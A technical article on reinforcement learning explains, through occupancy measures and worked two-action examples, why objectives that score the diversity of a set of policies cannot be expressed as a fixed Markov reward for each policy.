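# Why the diversity of a set of policies cannot be written as a fixed reward for each policy

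## Policies, occupancy measures and what a Markov reward can rank

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to get higher rewards over time. Most work looks for a single good policy, but a smaller body of work trains several policies at once to do the same task in different ways. The usual method doesn't fit this goal well, because it rewards each policy separately and diversity is a property of the set.

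Suppose two robots of the same build must walk well and walk differently from one another. The obvious reward for walking well is forward speed minus a penalty for energy use, but if both robots train on it, they may learn the same gait. Rewarding one robot for trotting and the other for bounding does separate them, but the designer then has to pick the two gaits by hand, and the task doesn't call for any particular gait.

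Having more than one gait is useful in practice. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) taught a four-legged robot 11 gaits over seven kinds of terrain and compared their energy use, body steadiness and smoothness of joint motion. Every gait was best for some combination of terrain, speed and criterion. The trot, which robots usually settle into on flat ground, generally kept the body steadiest in more than half of the combinations of speed and terrain but used the least energy in only about a quarter. The variety came from a network of oscillators that imposed the order in which the legs move, while the reward was the same for all 11 gaits. According to Bellegarda and Ijspeert, training that optimises the choice of gait together with the control of the legs typically converges to a single gait.

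In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) made diversity part of the training objective. They trained sets of ten policies for a simulated two-legged walker and required each policy to earn at least 90% of the best achievable reward. On a standing task, some policies stood on both legs, while others stood on the left or right leg alone, spread their legs or stamped. The researchers then disturbed the simulation, gave each policy ten attempts and kept the most successful one. Under larger disturbances, the selected policy earned roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained only on the task reward.

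### The decision process and its rewards

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution μ over starting states, and a reward r(s, a). The discounted version adds a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. For a legged robot, the state would include joint angles and the tilt of the body. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025), the actions are target positions for the joints, which a simpler controller then tracks. In the theory below, S and A are finite. Real joint angles vary continuously, so we treat them as rounded to a fine grid.

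A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. Such a policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. For maximising reward, some stationary policy does as well as any policy that uses the whole history, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues note in their survey, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026).

A Markov reward is a number attached to each state-action pair, regardless of how the robot reached that state. A fixed reward is chosen by the designer before training and does not change with any policy. These are separate properties. If someone rewrites the table of numbers r(s, a) between training updates, the reward is still Markov at every moment but no longer fixed.

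### Occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning judges a policy by its expected return, which one can compute in two ways. The discounted return is

J = (1 − γ) E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards. The average-reward return uses equal weights instead. It is the limit, as T grows, of the expected mean of the first T rewards.

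Both depend on the policy only through how often it visits each state-action pair. The occupancy measure d records those frequencies. In the discounted case

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),  with t = 0, 1, 2, …

and in the average-reward case d(s, a) is the long-run fraction of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, give both definitions. For the average-reward case they assume that every policy has a unique stationary distribution, meaning that its long-run frequencies do not depend on where it starts. Either way d is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Some authors leave out the factor (1 − γ), which multiplies every return by the same constant and changes no ranking.

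The link between d and the return takes one step. The expected reward at time t is the sum of r(s, a) Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) over all pairs. Multiply by (1 − γ)γᵗ, add over t, and collect everything that multiplies r(s, a): it is exactly d(s, a). Hence

J = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) = r · d,

the inner product of two lists of numbers, one entry per state-action pair. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove the identity for both kinds of return.

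Not every probability distribution over pairs is the occupancy measure of some policy, because the robot can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. In the discounted case this gives one equation for each state s:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the time spent in s. On the right stand the share of s as a starting state and the flow into s from the previous step. Adding the equations over all states shows that the entries of d sum to 1, so that condition needs no separate mention. In the average-reward case the starting term drops out and γ becomes 1, and one has to add the condition that the total is 1.

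These flow constraints, together with d(s, a) ≥ 0, describe a convex polytope: a bounded region with flat sides that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The converse also holds, and every point of the polytope belongs to some policy. To recover it, divide:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′),  summing over the actions a′,

in every state that d visits, and choose anything in the others. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this construction for the average-cost case. It also counts |S| independent equations among the constraints, which leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, as many as there are free probabilities in a policy.

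The midpoint between two occupancy measures therefore belongs to a policy, but usually not to the one that averages the two policies' action probabilities. In each state, the midpoint's policy gives more weight to whichever of the two policies visits that state more. So the return is linear in d but not in π. Müller and Montúfar show that the discounted return, as a function of the action probabilities, is a ratio of two polynomials whose degree can be as high as the number of states. From here on, "linear" means linear in d.

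### Two actions

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions, a and b. One may read a as a trotting stride and b as a bounding stride. Two policies choose a with probabilities p₁ and p₂, so their occupancy measures are

d₁ = (p₁, 1 − p₁) and d₂ = (p₂, 1 − p₂).

The example and its arithmetic do not come from a published source. With a single state, the flow constraint only requires the two entries of the occupancy measure to sum to 1, so the polytope is the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

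Let a stride of type a earn 3 and a stride of type b earn 1, and let p₁ = 0.7. Then

J = 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.4.

The discount factor drops out because all steps are alike. Under the same reward, a policy with p₂ = 0.2 earns 1.4, and the best policy always chooses a and earns 3.

### What a fixed reward can rank

Since J = r · d, a fixed reward ranks policies by a linear function of their occupancy measures, and the points of equal return form parallel flat sections of the polytope. If d is a weighted average of two occupancy measures, its return is the same weighted average of their returns. Its return therefore can't exceed the higher of the two, and if the two returns are equal, every weighted average of the two measures has that same return.

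In the two-action example, the return is r(b) + (r(a) − r(b))p, where p is the probability of a. Only the sign of r(a) − r(b) affects the order of the policies, so every fixed reward gives one of three rankings: more a is better, less a is better, or all policies are equal. No fixed reward can therefore rank p = 0.5 above both of its neighbours.

For larger problems, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for whether two rewards rank all policies identically. The test uses only the part of each reward that lies along directions in which occupancy measures can differ. The rankings agree exactly when those parts point in the same direction. For instance, adding 5 to every entry of r raises every return by 5 and changes no ranking.

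For any reward, some deterministic policy, one that takes a single action in each state, is optimal. In each state it takes an action with the highest value, counting both the immediate reward and the rewards that follow, and if several actions tie it can take any one of them. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the occupancy measures of deterministic policies are exactly the corners of the polytope. Suppose the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy were a weighted average of two others. The average is zero only where both are zero, so both of their policies would avoid every action that the deterministic policy avoids. They would then act as it does in every state it visits and have the same occupancy measure, which is a contradiction. Conversely, every corner is the unique maximum of some linear function. With that function as the reward, some deterministic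 policy is optimal, and its occupancy measure must be that corner.

Finding an optimal policy thus means maximising a linear function over a polytope, which is a linear programme. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) credits the idea to Manne (1960).

The "walk well" half of the robots' task requires each robot to earn at least 90% of the best return. This is a single linear inequality on d that restricts d to part of the polytope. With the rewards 3 and 1 above, the inequality is 1 + 2p ≥ 2.7, so p can be anywhere from 0.85 to 1. Each robot can choose any p in that range, and the inequality does not affect whether they choose the same one.

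### Successor features

For a real robot the list of state-action pairs is far too long to write down. Researchers therefore often describe each pair by a short vector of features φ(s, a). In the DOMiNO experiments of Zahavy and colleagues these were mainly the positions and velocities of the walker's joints. The successor features of a policy are the average feature vector it experiences:

ψ = Σ φ(s, a) d(s, a).

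The successor features ψ are a linear function of d, so blending two occupancy measures blends their successor features in the same proportions. If the features are one-hot, so that each state-action pair has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, then ψ is d. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), then the return is w · ψ (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021, *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*). Anything true of returns as linear functions of d therefore also holds for such rewards with ψ in place of d.

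The shorter description loses information, because different occupancy measures can share the same ψ. A trotting robot moves diagonally opposite legs together, while a pacing robot moves the two legs on one side together. If the features record each joint separately, the two gaits could have the same average for every joint and differ only in which legs move at the same time. A measure of difference based on ψ would then be zero. One-hot features avoid this problem, so the exact arguments are easiest to state in terms of d.

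### Several policies, several rewards

A population is an ordered list of n policies trained in separate copies of the same environment. One policy's actions do not affect the states another encounters, and they affect its rewards only if the designer makes the reward depend on them. Each of the occupancy measures d₁, …, dₙ can therefore lie anywhere in the same polytope, whatever the others are.

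A designer using fixed rewards can choose a common reward, which is one table r for all policies, or indexed rewards, which are a separate table rᵢ for each policy i. Policy i earns r · dᵢ under a common reward and rᵢ · dᵢ under indexed rewards. A common reward is the special case of indexed rewards in which all the tables are equal.

Indexed rewards can produce different behaviour. In the two-action example, suppose the first robot gets a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, and the second gets 0 for a and 1 for b. Training drives p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0, which makes the two robots as different as possible. But these rewards fix in advance which robot takes which action, and the original request left that open. No list of fixed rewards, common or indexed, can make both assignments optimal without also making two identical robots optimal.

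## Objectives that score the diversity of a set of policies

Researchers have proposed many ways to score the diversity of a set of policies, and none has become standard. Each score is a set-level objective, a function F(d₁, …, dₙ) of all the policies' behaviour. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, studied scores for any collection of objects with known distances between them. They required a score to rise when any distance grows, to fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct object, and to change continuously with the distances. None of the existing scores they examined met all three. They constructed two that do, but both are NP-hard to compute and too slow for practical use.

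The comparison with fixed rewards depends on the curvature of F in each policy's occupancy measure dᵢ, with the others held fixed, and on whether a clone population can reach the highest score. F is convex in dᵢ if its value at a blend of two occupancy measures is never above the same blend of its values at each, concave if it is never below, and linear if the two are always equal. The two-action example from the previous section gives values for both properties, none of which come from a published source.

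### Correlation and squared distance

The simplest objective is the negative correlation of successor features,

F = −Σ ψᵢ · ψⱼ,  summed over all pairs i < j.

"Correlation" here means the plain inner product. In their paper on successor features, Zahavy and colleagues add policies one at a time and score each new policy by the negative inner product of its ψ with the average ψ of the earlier policies. Summing the negative inner products over all pairs of policies extends this score to a whole population.

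With one-hot features and two policies in the two-action example,

F = −[p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

The pair (0.7, 0.2) scores −0.38. The best pairs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), score 0, while two identical policies score at most −0.5, at p = 0.5. For a given p₂, F is a straight line in p₁ with slope 1 − 2p₂, so it has no curvature in p₁. The policies are still coupled because the slope depends on p₂. The first policy should always choose a if p₂ is below 0.5 and always choose b if p₂ is above it.

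In some other environments, clones are optimal for F. Suppose a start state offers two routes to a final state, where the robot stays forever. One route is direct, the other passes through an intermediate state, and γ = 0.9. The long route's occupancy measure has entries 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81, and the direct route's has 0.1 and 0.9. The routes begin with different actions, so their occupancy measures overlap only in the final state, and their inner product is 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. The long route's inner product with itself is only 0.674, and the direct route's is 0.82. Since F is linear in each policy separately, one of these three pairs must be optimal, and here both policies in the optimal pair take the long route. The inner product is small when two policies visit different states, but also when both spread their time thinly over the same states.

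Squared distance removes this loophole. Expanding it gives

‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖² = ‖ψ₁‖² + ‖ψ₂‖² − 2 ψ₁ · ψ₂.

The last term is twice the correlation objective. The first two terms make F convex in each policy's occupancy measure. Clones score zero and any two policies with different ψ score more, so clones are optimal only if every policy has the same ψ. In the two-action example, the squared distance is 2(p₁ − p₂)², which is 0.5 for (0.7, 0.2) and 2 for (1, 0). Zahavy and colleagues begin the derivation of DOMiNO with this two-policy objective. They point out that apprenticeship learning, in which a program imitates an expert, minimises the same quantity.

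For larger populations, one can add up the squared distances between all pairs of policies. Maximizing this sum rules out a population of identical policies, but some policies can still coincide. Unsquared distances have the same weakness. Mironov and Prokhorenkova placed 16 points in a unit square and found that the average distance between points is highest, at 0.91, with four points in each corner. A visibly more varied arrangement averaged 0.71.

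Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small environment with five optimal policies, which they represent as the four corners and the centre of a square with sides of length 2. Replacing the central policy with a second copy of a corner policy raises the sum of the pairwise distances from about 19.3 to about 20.5, so the set of all five does not maximise the mean pairwise distance.

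### Distance to the nearest policy

DOMiNO's main objective compares each policy only with its nearest neighbour in the population:

F = ½ Σ minⱼ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖²,  summed over i, with j ≠ i.

*Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) uses the same objective but averages over the policies instead of halving the sum, which doesn't change how sets of policies rank when n is fixed. It measures diversity with features chosen for each robot task. When the robot pushes a cube, for example, the feature is the cube's path across the table. When it presses a button, the features are the robot's poses and the contact forces between the robot and the button. Policies that differ only in features that were not chosen count as identical.

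For two policies this objective is the squared distance between them, so it is convex. With three or more, taking the minimum destroys the convexity, as a small calculation shows. The calculation does not come from a published source. Give action a the feature 1 and action b the feature 0, so that ψ is simply the probability p. Put one policy at 0, another at 1, and a third at x, where x is at most 1/2. The policies at 0 and x are each other's nearest neighbours, at distance x, and the policy at 1 is 1 − x from its nearest neighbour. Without the factor ½, the score is

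2x² + (1 − x)².

The score is 1 at x = 0, falls to 0.67 at x = 1/3 and rises to 0.75 at x = 1/2. The other half of the range is the mirror image, so the curve has two dips with a peak between them and is neither convex nor concave. The score is highest at the ends, where the third policy duplicates one of the others, and even spacing, at x = 1/2, is only a local maximum. A third policy that moves in whichever direction raises the score settles in the middle if it starts between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise becomes a duplicate.

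Squaring causes this preference because it makes one large gap count for more than several medium ones. With unsquared distances, the score is x + x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which rises from 1 when two policies are identical to 1.5 when the three are evenly spaced. The effect of squaring grows with the population. If nine of ten policies are at 0 and the tenth is at 1, the squared score is 1, while ten evenly spaced policies score only 10/81, or about 0.12.

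The preference for duplicates arises when the feature space has too little room to keep all the policies far apart. With three actions and one-hot features, three policies that each always take a different action are as far apart as policies can be, so making two of them identical would lower the score. A robot's many joint features probably give policies more room than a single line does, so the problem may seldom arise there.

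Mironov and Prokhorenkova expect that optimising the unsquared sum will spread points out, and they criticise it only as a way to compare collections. A collection of eight different points, each appearing twice, scores zero because every point has a copy at distance zero. A collection with fifteen copies of one point and a single different point scores higher, although it has only two distinct points.

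Braun and colleagues use the logarithm of the nearest-neighbour distance in the first stage of their method, which searches over whole trajectories. This form comes from a standard way of estimating entropy from samples. In the three-policy case it gives 2 log x + log(1 − x), which rises as x increases to 1/2 and falls without limit as x approaches 0, so a single duplicate gives the worst possible score.

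DOMiNO's Van der Waals variant has a target distance ℓ₀. Let ℓᵢ be the distance from policy i to its nearest neighbour. Then

F = Σ ( ½ ℓᵢ² − ⅕ ℓᵢ⁵ / ℓ₀³ ).

The name refers to forces between atoms, which repel at short range and attract at longer range. The derivative of each term with respect to ℓᵢ is ℓᵢ(1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³), which is positive below ℓ₀, zero at ℓ₀ and negative above it. Each term is therefore largest when the nearest neighbour is ℓ₀ away.

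In the two-action example with one-hot features, the distance between two policies is √2 |p₁ − p₂|. If ℓ₀ is √2/2, any two policies whose probabilities differ by 0.5, such as (0.7, 0.2), are optimal and score 0.3. Clones score 0 and the fully separated pair (1, 0) scores −4.4, so too much separation can score lower than none under this objective. Clones are never optimal if different values of ψ are available, because a small separation gives a positive score.

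A well-chosen target also removes the preference for a duplicate. In the three-policy case with ℓ₀ = 1/2, even spacing scores 0.225 and the duplicate scores −1.1. If the target is much larger than any available distance, the attractive term has little effect and the preference returns. With ℓ₀ = 2, the duplicate scores 0.475 and even spacing scores 0.373.

### Diversity subject to a near-optimal return

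None of these objectives takes account of whether the policies do their task well. DOMiNO therefore solves a constrained problem:

maximise F(d₁, …, dₙ) subject to r · dᵢ ≥ α v* for every i.

Here r is the fixed task reward, v* is the best achievable return, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Setting α = 0.9 gives the 90% requirement of the walker experiments. Nobody knows v* in advance, so Zahavy and colleagues train one policy in the set on the task reward alone and use its return as an estimate of v*. A lower α admits more policies and leaves more room for diversity. If no reward is negative, α = 0 removes the requirement.

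In the two-action example, the 90% requirement keeps each p between 0.85 and 1, which reduces the largest possible squared distance from 2 to 2 × 0.15² = 0.045. With α = 0.5 and the same rewards of 3 and 1, p can be as low as 0.25, and the largest squared distance is 1.125. The constraint also gives the allowed region new corners. One is the policy with p = 0.85, which is not deterministic because it mixes the two actions.

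Since the requirement applies to each policy separately, all the coupling in the constrained problem comes from F.

### Mutual information

Another family of objectives asks how easily an observer could tell the policies apart from the states they visit. Pick a policy index Z at random, with probability q(z) for policy z, usually 1/n. Then draw a state S from that policy's state distribution d_z(s), which is d_z(s, a) summed over actions. The mixture m(s) = Σ q(z) d_z(s) is the distribution of states for an observer who doesn't know which policy is acting. The mutual information between Z and S measures how much the state reveals about the index:

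I(Z; S) = Σ q(z) Σ d_z(s) [ log q(z | s) − log q(z) ],

where the first sum runs over policies, the second over states, and q(z | s) is the probability that policy z is acting given the state s. DIAYN (short for "Diversity is all you need"), a widely used method for learning skills without a task reward, maximises this quantity together with some terms for the randomness of the actions.

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues rewrite it as an average divergence. By Bayes' rule, q(z | s) = q(z) d_z(s) / m(s). The factor q(z) cancels when log q(z) is subtracted, which leaves

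I(Z; S) = Σ q(z) Σ d_z(s) log( d_z(s) / m(s) ) = Σ q(z) KL(d_z ‖ m).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The mutual information is the average KL divergence of the policies from their mixture.

Splitting the logarithm gives a third form. The part with log m(s) collapses because the q(z) d_z(s) add up to m(s), so

I(Z; S) = −Σ m(s) log m(s) + Σ q(z) Σ d_z(s) log d_z(s) = H(m) − Σ q(z) H(d_z),

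where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads. Mutual information is thus the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the members. A high score requires a population that covers many states and members that each cover few.

The two-action example has only one state, so the calculation must use state-action pairs. For the pair (0.7, 0.2), the mixture's action probabilities are (0.45, 0.55) and its entropy is 0.688 nats. The two policies' entropies are 0.611 and 0.500, which average 0.556, so the mutual information is about 0.13. The mutual information is log 2, or 0.69, for the pair (1, 0) and 0 for clones. In general, n equally likely policies reach the maximum, log n, as soon as no two of them visit the same state. Moving them further apart after that does not change the mutual information, whereas the distance objectives would keep rising.

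The divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, and m depends linearly on the members, so mutual information is convex in each policy's occupancy measure. Minimising it is a convex MDP, and Zahavy and colleagues show that GAIL, an imitation method, has this form, with the agent as one policy and the expert as the other. Maximising it is not a convex MDP, and the paper on successor features warns that a convex function can have several separate local maxima, so training may stop at a set that is less diverse than the best one. The paper presents this as an observation about the objective and adds that random starts and noisy updates may reduce the problem in practice.

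With the other policies fixed, the objective is a convex function of one policy's state distribution, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope of possible state distributions. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the skills that maximise mutual information lie at corners of this polytope, so each of them is optimal for some reward function. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes the same geometry for skills that begin in a given state, and interprets the highest achievable mutual information as the radius of the region the agent can reach from that state.

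When there are more policies than corners, some policies must share a corner. The two-action example has only two corners. With three policies, mutual information is 0.64 when two policies share a corner and the third is at the other, and 0.46 when the three are evenly spaced. The sum of squared pairwise distances is also higher in the first case, at 2 compared with 1.5. Larger environments usually have far more corners than a population has policies.

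Other divergences can replace KL. In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) score a new player by a general divergence between its occupancy measure and that of the existing population, with the opponents held fixed. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough, because a slight change in policy can greatly change the reward, for instance in a maze. They therefore add a second score based on results against different opponents. The same objection applies to every objective in this section that is based only on which states policies visit.

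### Entropy of the pooled states

If the aim is to explore an environment with several robots at once, it seems natural to maximise the entropy of all the states they visit between them. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, study this objective, H(m) with equal weights. Rearranging the formula for mutual information gives

H(m) = average of H(d_z) + I(Z; S).

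A population can therefore score well because its members differ or because each one explores widely. De Paola and colleagues note that a population can score highly when every agent follows the same entropy-maximising policy.

A population of clones can always reach the maximum pooled entropy. The polytope of occupancy measures is convex, so the average of any optimal population's occupancy measures belongs to some policy, and n copies of that policy produce the same pooled distribution. In the two-action example, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both score log 2, as does every other pair with p₁ + p₂ = 1. Mutual information distinguishes these pairs because it subtracts the policies' own entropy. Pooled entropy is concave in each policy's occupancy measure.

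De Paola and colleagues then optimise a different quantity, the expected entropy of the states that the agents visit in a limited number of episodes. Suppose each of two policies in the two-action example acts only once. The pair (1, 0) always produces one a and one b, so the entropy is log 2. Clones with p = 0.5 produce the same action twice in half of all trials, so their expected entropy is half of log 2. Specialised policies therefore have an advantage when samples are short. The averaging argument does not apply to this quantity because it generally depends on the distribution of whole trajectories, not only on occupancy measures.

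A set of identical policies can also maximize an objective based on robustness. In this objective, an adversary picks the worst reward weights w of length at most 1 for the set, and the score is the return of whichever policy in the set does best under w. Zahavy and colleagues prove in the paper on successor features that the single policy with the shortest ψ already achieves the highest possible score, so a set of copies of that policy is optimal, even though a varied set might seem harder for the adversary to exploit. They suggest that this explains why an earlier method built on the objective ended up with only a few active policies.

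### Determinants

Parker-Holder and colleagues score a population by the volume it spans. They describe each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states, then compute a similarity kᵢⱼ for every pair, which is 1 for identical policies and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The score is the determinant of the matrix of these similarities. For two policies, it is 1 − k₁₂². If any two policies in a population are identical, two rows of the matrix are equal and the determinant is 0. In the three-policy case, with similarity exp(−2 × distance²), the score is 0 when one policy duplicates another and 0.35 when the three are evenly spaced.

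They add this determinant, with a weight λ, to the sum of the policies' returns. They prove that, for some λ, only a population of distinct optimal policies maximises the total. The result holds in a finite environment that has at least as many optimal deterministic policies as the population has members, if every other policy earns less by some margin. Their version covers deterministic policies, and *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) extends it to stochastic ones by comparing action distributions.

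The determinant can rise when objects become more alike. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example of three objects with pairwise similarities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Raising the first similarity to 0.3 raises the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312. The determinant is also zero for both a population with one duplicate and a population of clones.

The table compares the objectives. "No" in the third column assumes that the environment allows policies that the objective can tell apart.

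| Objective | Shape in one policy's occupancy measure | Can clones be optimal? | Best pairs in the two-action example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative correlation | Linear | In some environments | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Summed squared distances | Convex | No | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Squared nearest-neighbour distance | Convex for two policies, neither for more | No | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Van der Waals variant | Neither | No | Any pair at distance ℓ₀ |
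| Mutual information | Convex | No | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Pooled entropy | Concave | Always | Any pair with p₁ + p₂ = 1 |
| Worst-case return | Neither | Always | Any pair with 0.5 between p₁ and p₂, or equal to one of them |
| Determinant | Neither | No | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

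## The proof that no fixed rewards for the separate policies express diversity

Suppose a designer wants two robots to behave differently but can only train each on a fixed reward. The designer then needs two rewards that can together replace a diversity objective F. Whether such rewards exist depends on how closely they must match F.

Jᵢ denotes the score of policy i. With a fixed Markov reward, Jᵢ is the return rᵢ · dᵢ. The policies' scores combine into a total, usually their sum. In the two-action example, (a, b) means that policy 1 always takes a and policy 2 always takes b. The proofs and worked numbers below do not come from a published source unless the text names one.

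### Four meanings of "express"

Fixed rewards could express F in four senses:

- Same values: the total equals F for every population.
- Same ranking: the total puts any two populations in the same order as F does.
- Same optima: the populations with the highest total are exactly the populations with the highest F.
- One optimum: one chosen population that is optimal for F is the only population with the highest total.

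Rewards that give the same values as diversity also give the same ranking, and rewards that give the same ranking also give the same optima. So a proof that no rewards give the same optima also rules out rewards that give the same ranking or the same values.

Matching the values is more than a designer needs. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward gets its meaning from the preferences over policies it represents, and that its number means nothing by itself.

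Singling out one optimum, by contrast, is a weak requirement. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a reward can always single out a given policy if that policy is deterministic and stationary. The reward is 0 for the action that the chosen policy takes in each state and −1 for any other action. Skalse and Abate consider this form of the question trivial and instead require the reward to give the whole ranking of policies. They do so because training on a robotics problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to put the imperfect policies in the right order. Training a population has the same difficulty, since it can stop at a set that is less diverse than the best one.

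*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who names a set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, all the acceptable policies must tie for the highest return, which corresponds to requiring the same optima. In the looser version, every acceptable policy must earn more than every unacceptable one. Fixed rewards can express some requirements on populations only in the looser version. For example, suppose at least one of two robots must take a. A reward of 1 for a and 0 for b gives (a, a) a total of 2, (a, b) and (b, a) a total of 1, and (b, b) a total of 0. All three acceptable pairs beat the unacceptable one, but no fixed rewards make exactly those three tie for first place. Fixed rewards cannot express diversity even in the looser version.

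### The premises

The proofs assume that each policy's score depends only on its own behaviour, that the scores are fixed, and that the total rises whenever one score rises and the others stay the same.

Each policy trains in its own copy of the environment, so a reward defined on policy 2's states and actions scores policy 2 alone. In cooperative multi-agent learning, by contrast, several agents act in one shared environment, and the value of one agent's action can depend on what the others do. Some methods still give each agent a separate score. Value decomposition networks represent the value of a joint action as a sum with one term per agent, and a later method, QMIX, allows any combination that never falls when one agent's term rises. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that with either method, if each agent picks its own highest-scoring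 action, the resulting joint action also has the highest combined score.

*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives each policy its own reward, but recomputes it during training from the returns and behaviour of the whole population. This does not contradict the proofs, which concern fixed rewards, because policy 2's reward changes when policy 1 does.

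If the total did not have to rise with each score, fixed rewards could express any objective. Suppose the reward is 1 for a and 0 for b, so that Jᵢ = pᵢ. The squared distance between the two policies is then 2(J₁ − J₂)². But a policy that trains on this reward learns to take a whatever the other one does, so both end up taking a and the squared distance is 0. Only the formula that combines the scores measures diversity, and neither policy trains on that formula. The same construction works for every F, because each entry of an occupancy measure is the return of a reward that is 1 for that state-action pair and 0 for all others.

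Even a higher task return can lower the objective that Hedayatian and colleagues use. The objective is the sum of the policies' task returns minus a penalty for each pair of policies, which grows with the pair's returns and with how similarly the two policies behave. If four policies behave identically and have equal returns, raising one return by a small amount lowers the objective by half that amount. Hedayatian and colleagues found that following the objective in such cases made training extremely unstable, and they fixed the weight on the task reward at 1.

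### Preference reversal

In the two-action example, the squared distance is 2 for (a, b) and (b, a) and 0 for (a, a) and (b, b). Suppose fixed scores J₁ and J₂ gave the same ranking.

If policy 1 plays a, the objective ranks (a, b) above (a, a). Both populations have the same J₁, so (a, b) can have the higher total only if J₂(b) > J₂(a). If policy 1 plays b, the objective ranks (b, a) above (b, b), so by the same reasoning J₂(a) > J₂(b). No fixed J₂ satisfies both inequalities, so no fixed scores give the same ranking as the objective.

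The argument uses only the fact that both diverse pairs beat both pairs of clones, so it also rules out Abel and colleagues' looser version, in which (a, b) and (b, a) don't have to tie.

In other environments, the proof needs two behaviours x and y such that y is the better partner for x and x is the better partner for y. For the squared distance and mutual information, any two behaviours that score above zero together will do, because two identical policies score zero. With more than two policies, one can hold all but two fixed and look for such a pair of behaviours for those two. Requiring each policy to earn at least 90% of the best return doesn't remove the problem. In the two-action example, this requirement keeps each p between 0.85 and 1, and the best partner for a policy at either end of that range is at the other end.

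Negative correlation doesn't produce a reversal in every environment. In the earlier example with two routes to a final state, the long route is better for policy 2 whichever route policy 1 takes. The objective's only optimum is for both policies to take the long route, and a fixed reward for taking that route has the same single optimum. Fixed rewards work in this example because the objective is highest when the two policies are identical.

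The multi-agent literature calls this pattern nonmonotonicity. *MAVEN* (2019) defines a joint value function as nonmonotonic if the order in which one agent ranks its own actions depends on the other agents' actions. *QMIX* (2018) acknowledges that its method cannot represent such functions exactly, though it can approximate them better than a plain sum can. *MAVEN* also points out that a method may learn an optimal policy even when it can't represent the optimal values. Similarly, fixed rewards for a population can lead to one diverse pair without ranking the other pairs correctly.

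### Preferential independence

Economists studied this condition much earlier, in work on consumer choice. They asked when a sum with one term per good can represent a person's preferences between bundles of goods. If two bundles contain the same amount of a good, its term cancels out of the comparison. The person's preferences over some goods therefore can't depend on how much of the others they have. This property is called preferential independence. Preferences over gloves violate it, because someone with a left glove would rather have a right glove than a second left one, and someone with a right glove would rather have a left one.

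A population is like a bundle in which each policy fills one slot. Diversity violates preferential independence because the better behaviour for one slot depends on what fills the other, just as whether a left or right glove is better depends on which glove it will be paired with.

A ranking without reversals can always come from fixed scores, provided that the total can be any function that rises with each score. If F ranks each policy i's behaviours in the same order, ties included, whatever the other policies do, then the score Jᵢ can be the value of F with the other policies held at any fixed behaviour. These scores determine the ranking, but they need not be linear in dᵢ, so they need not be returns of a Markov reward.

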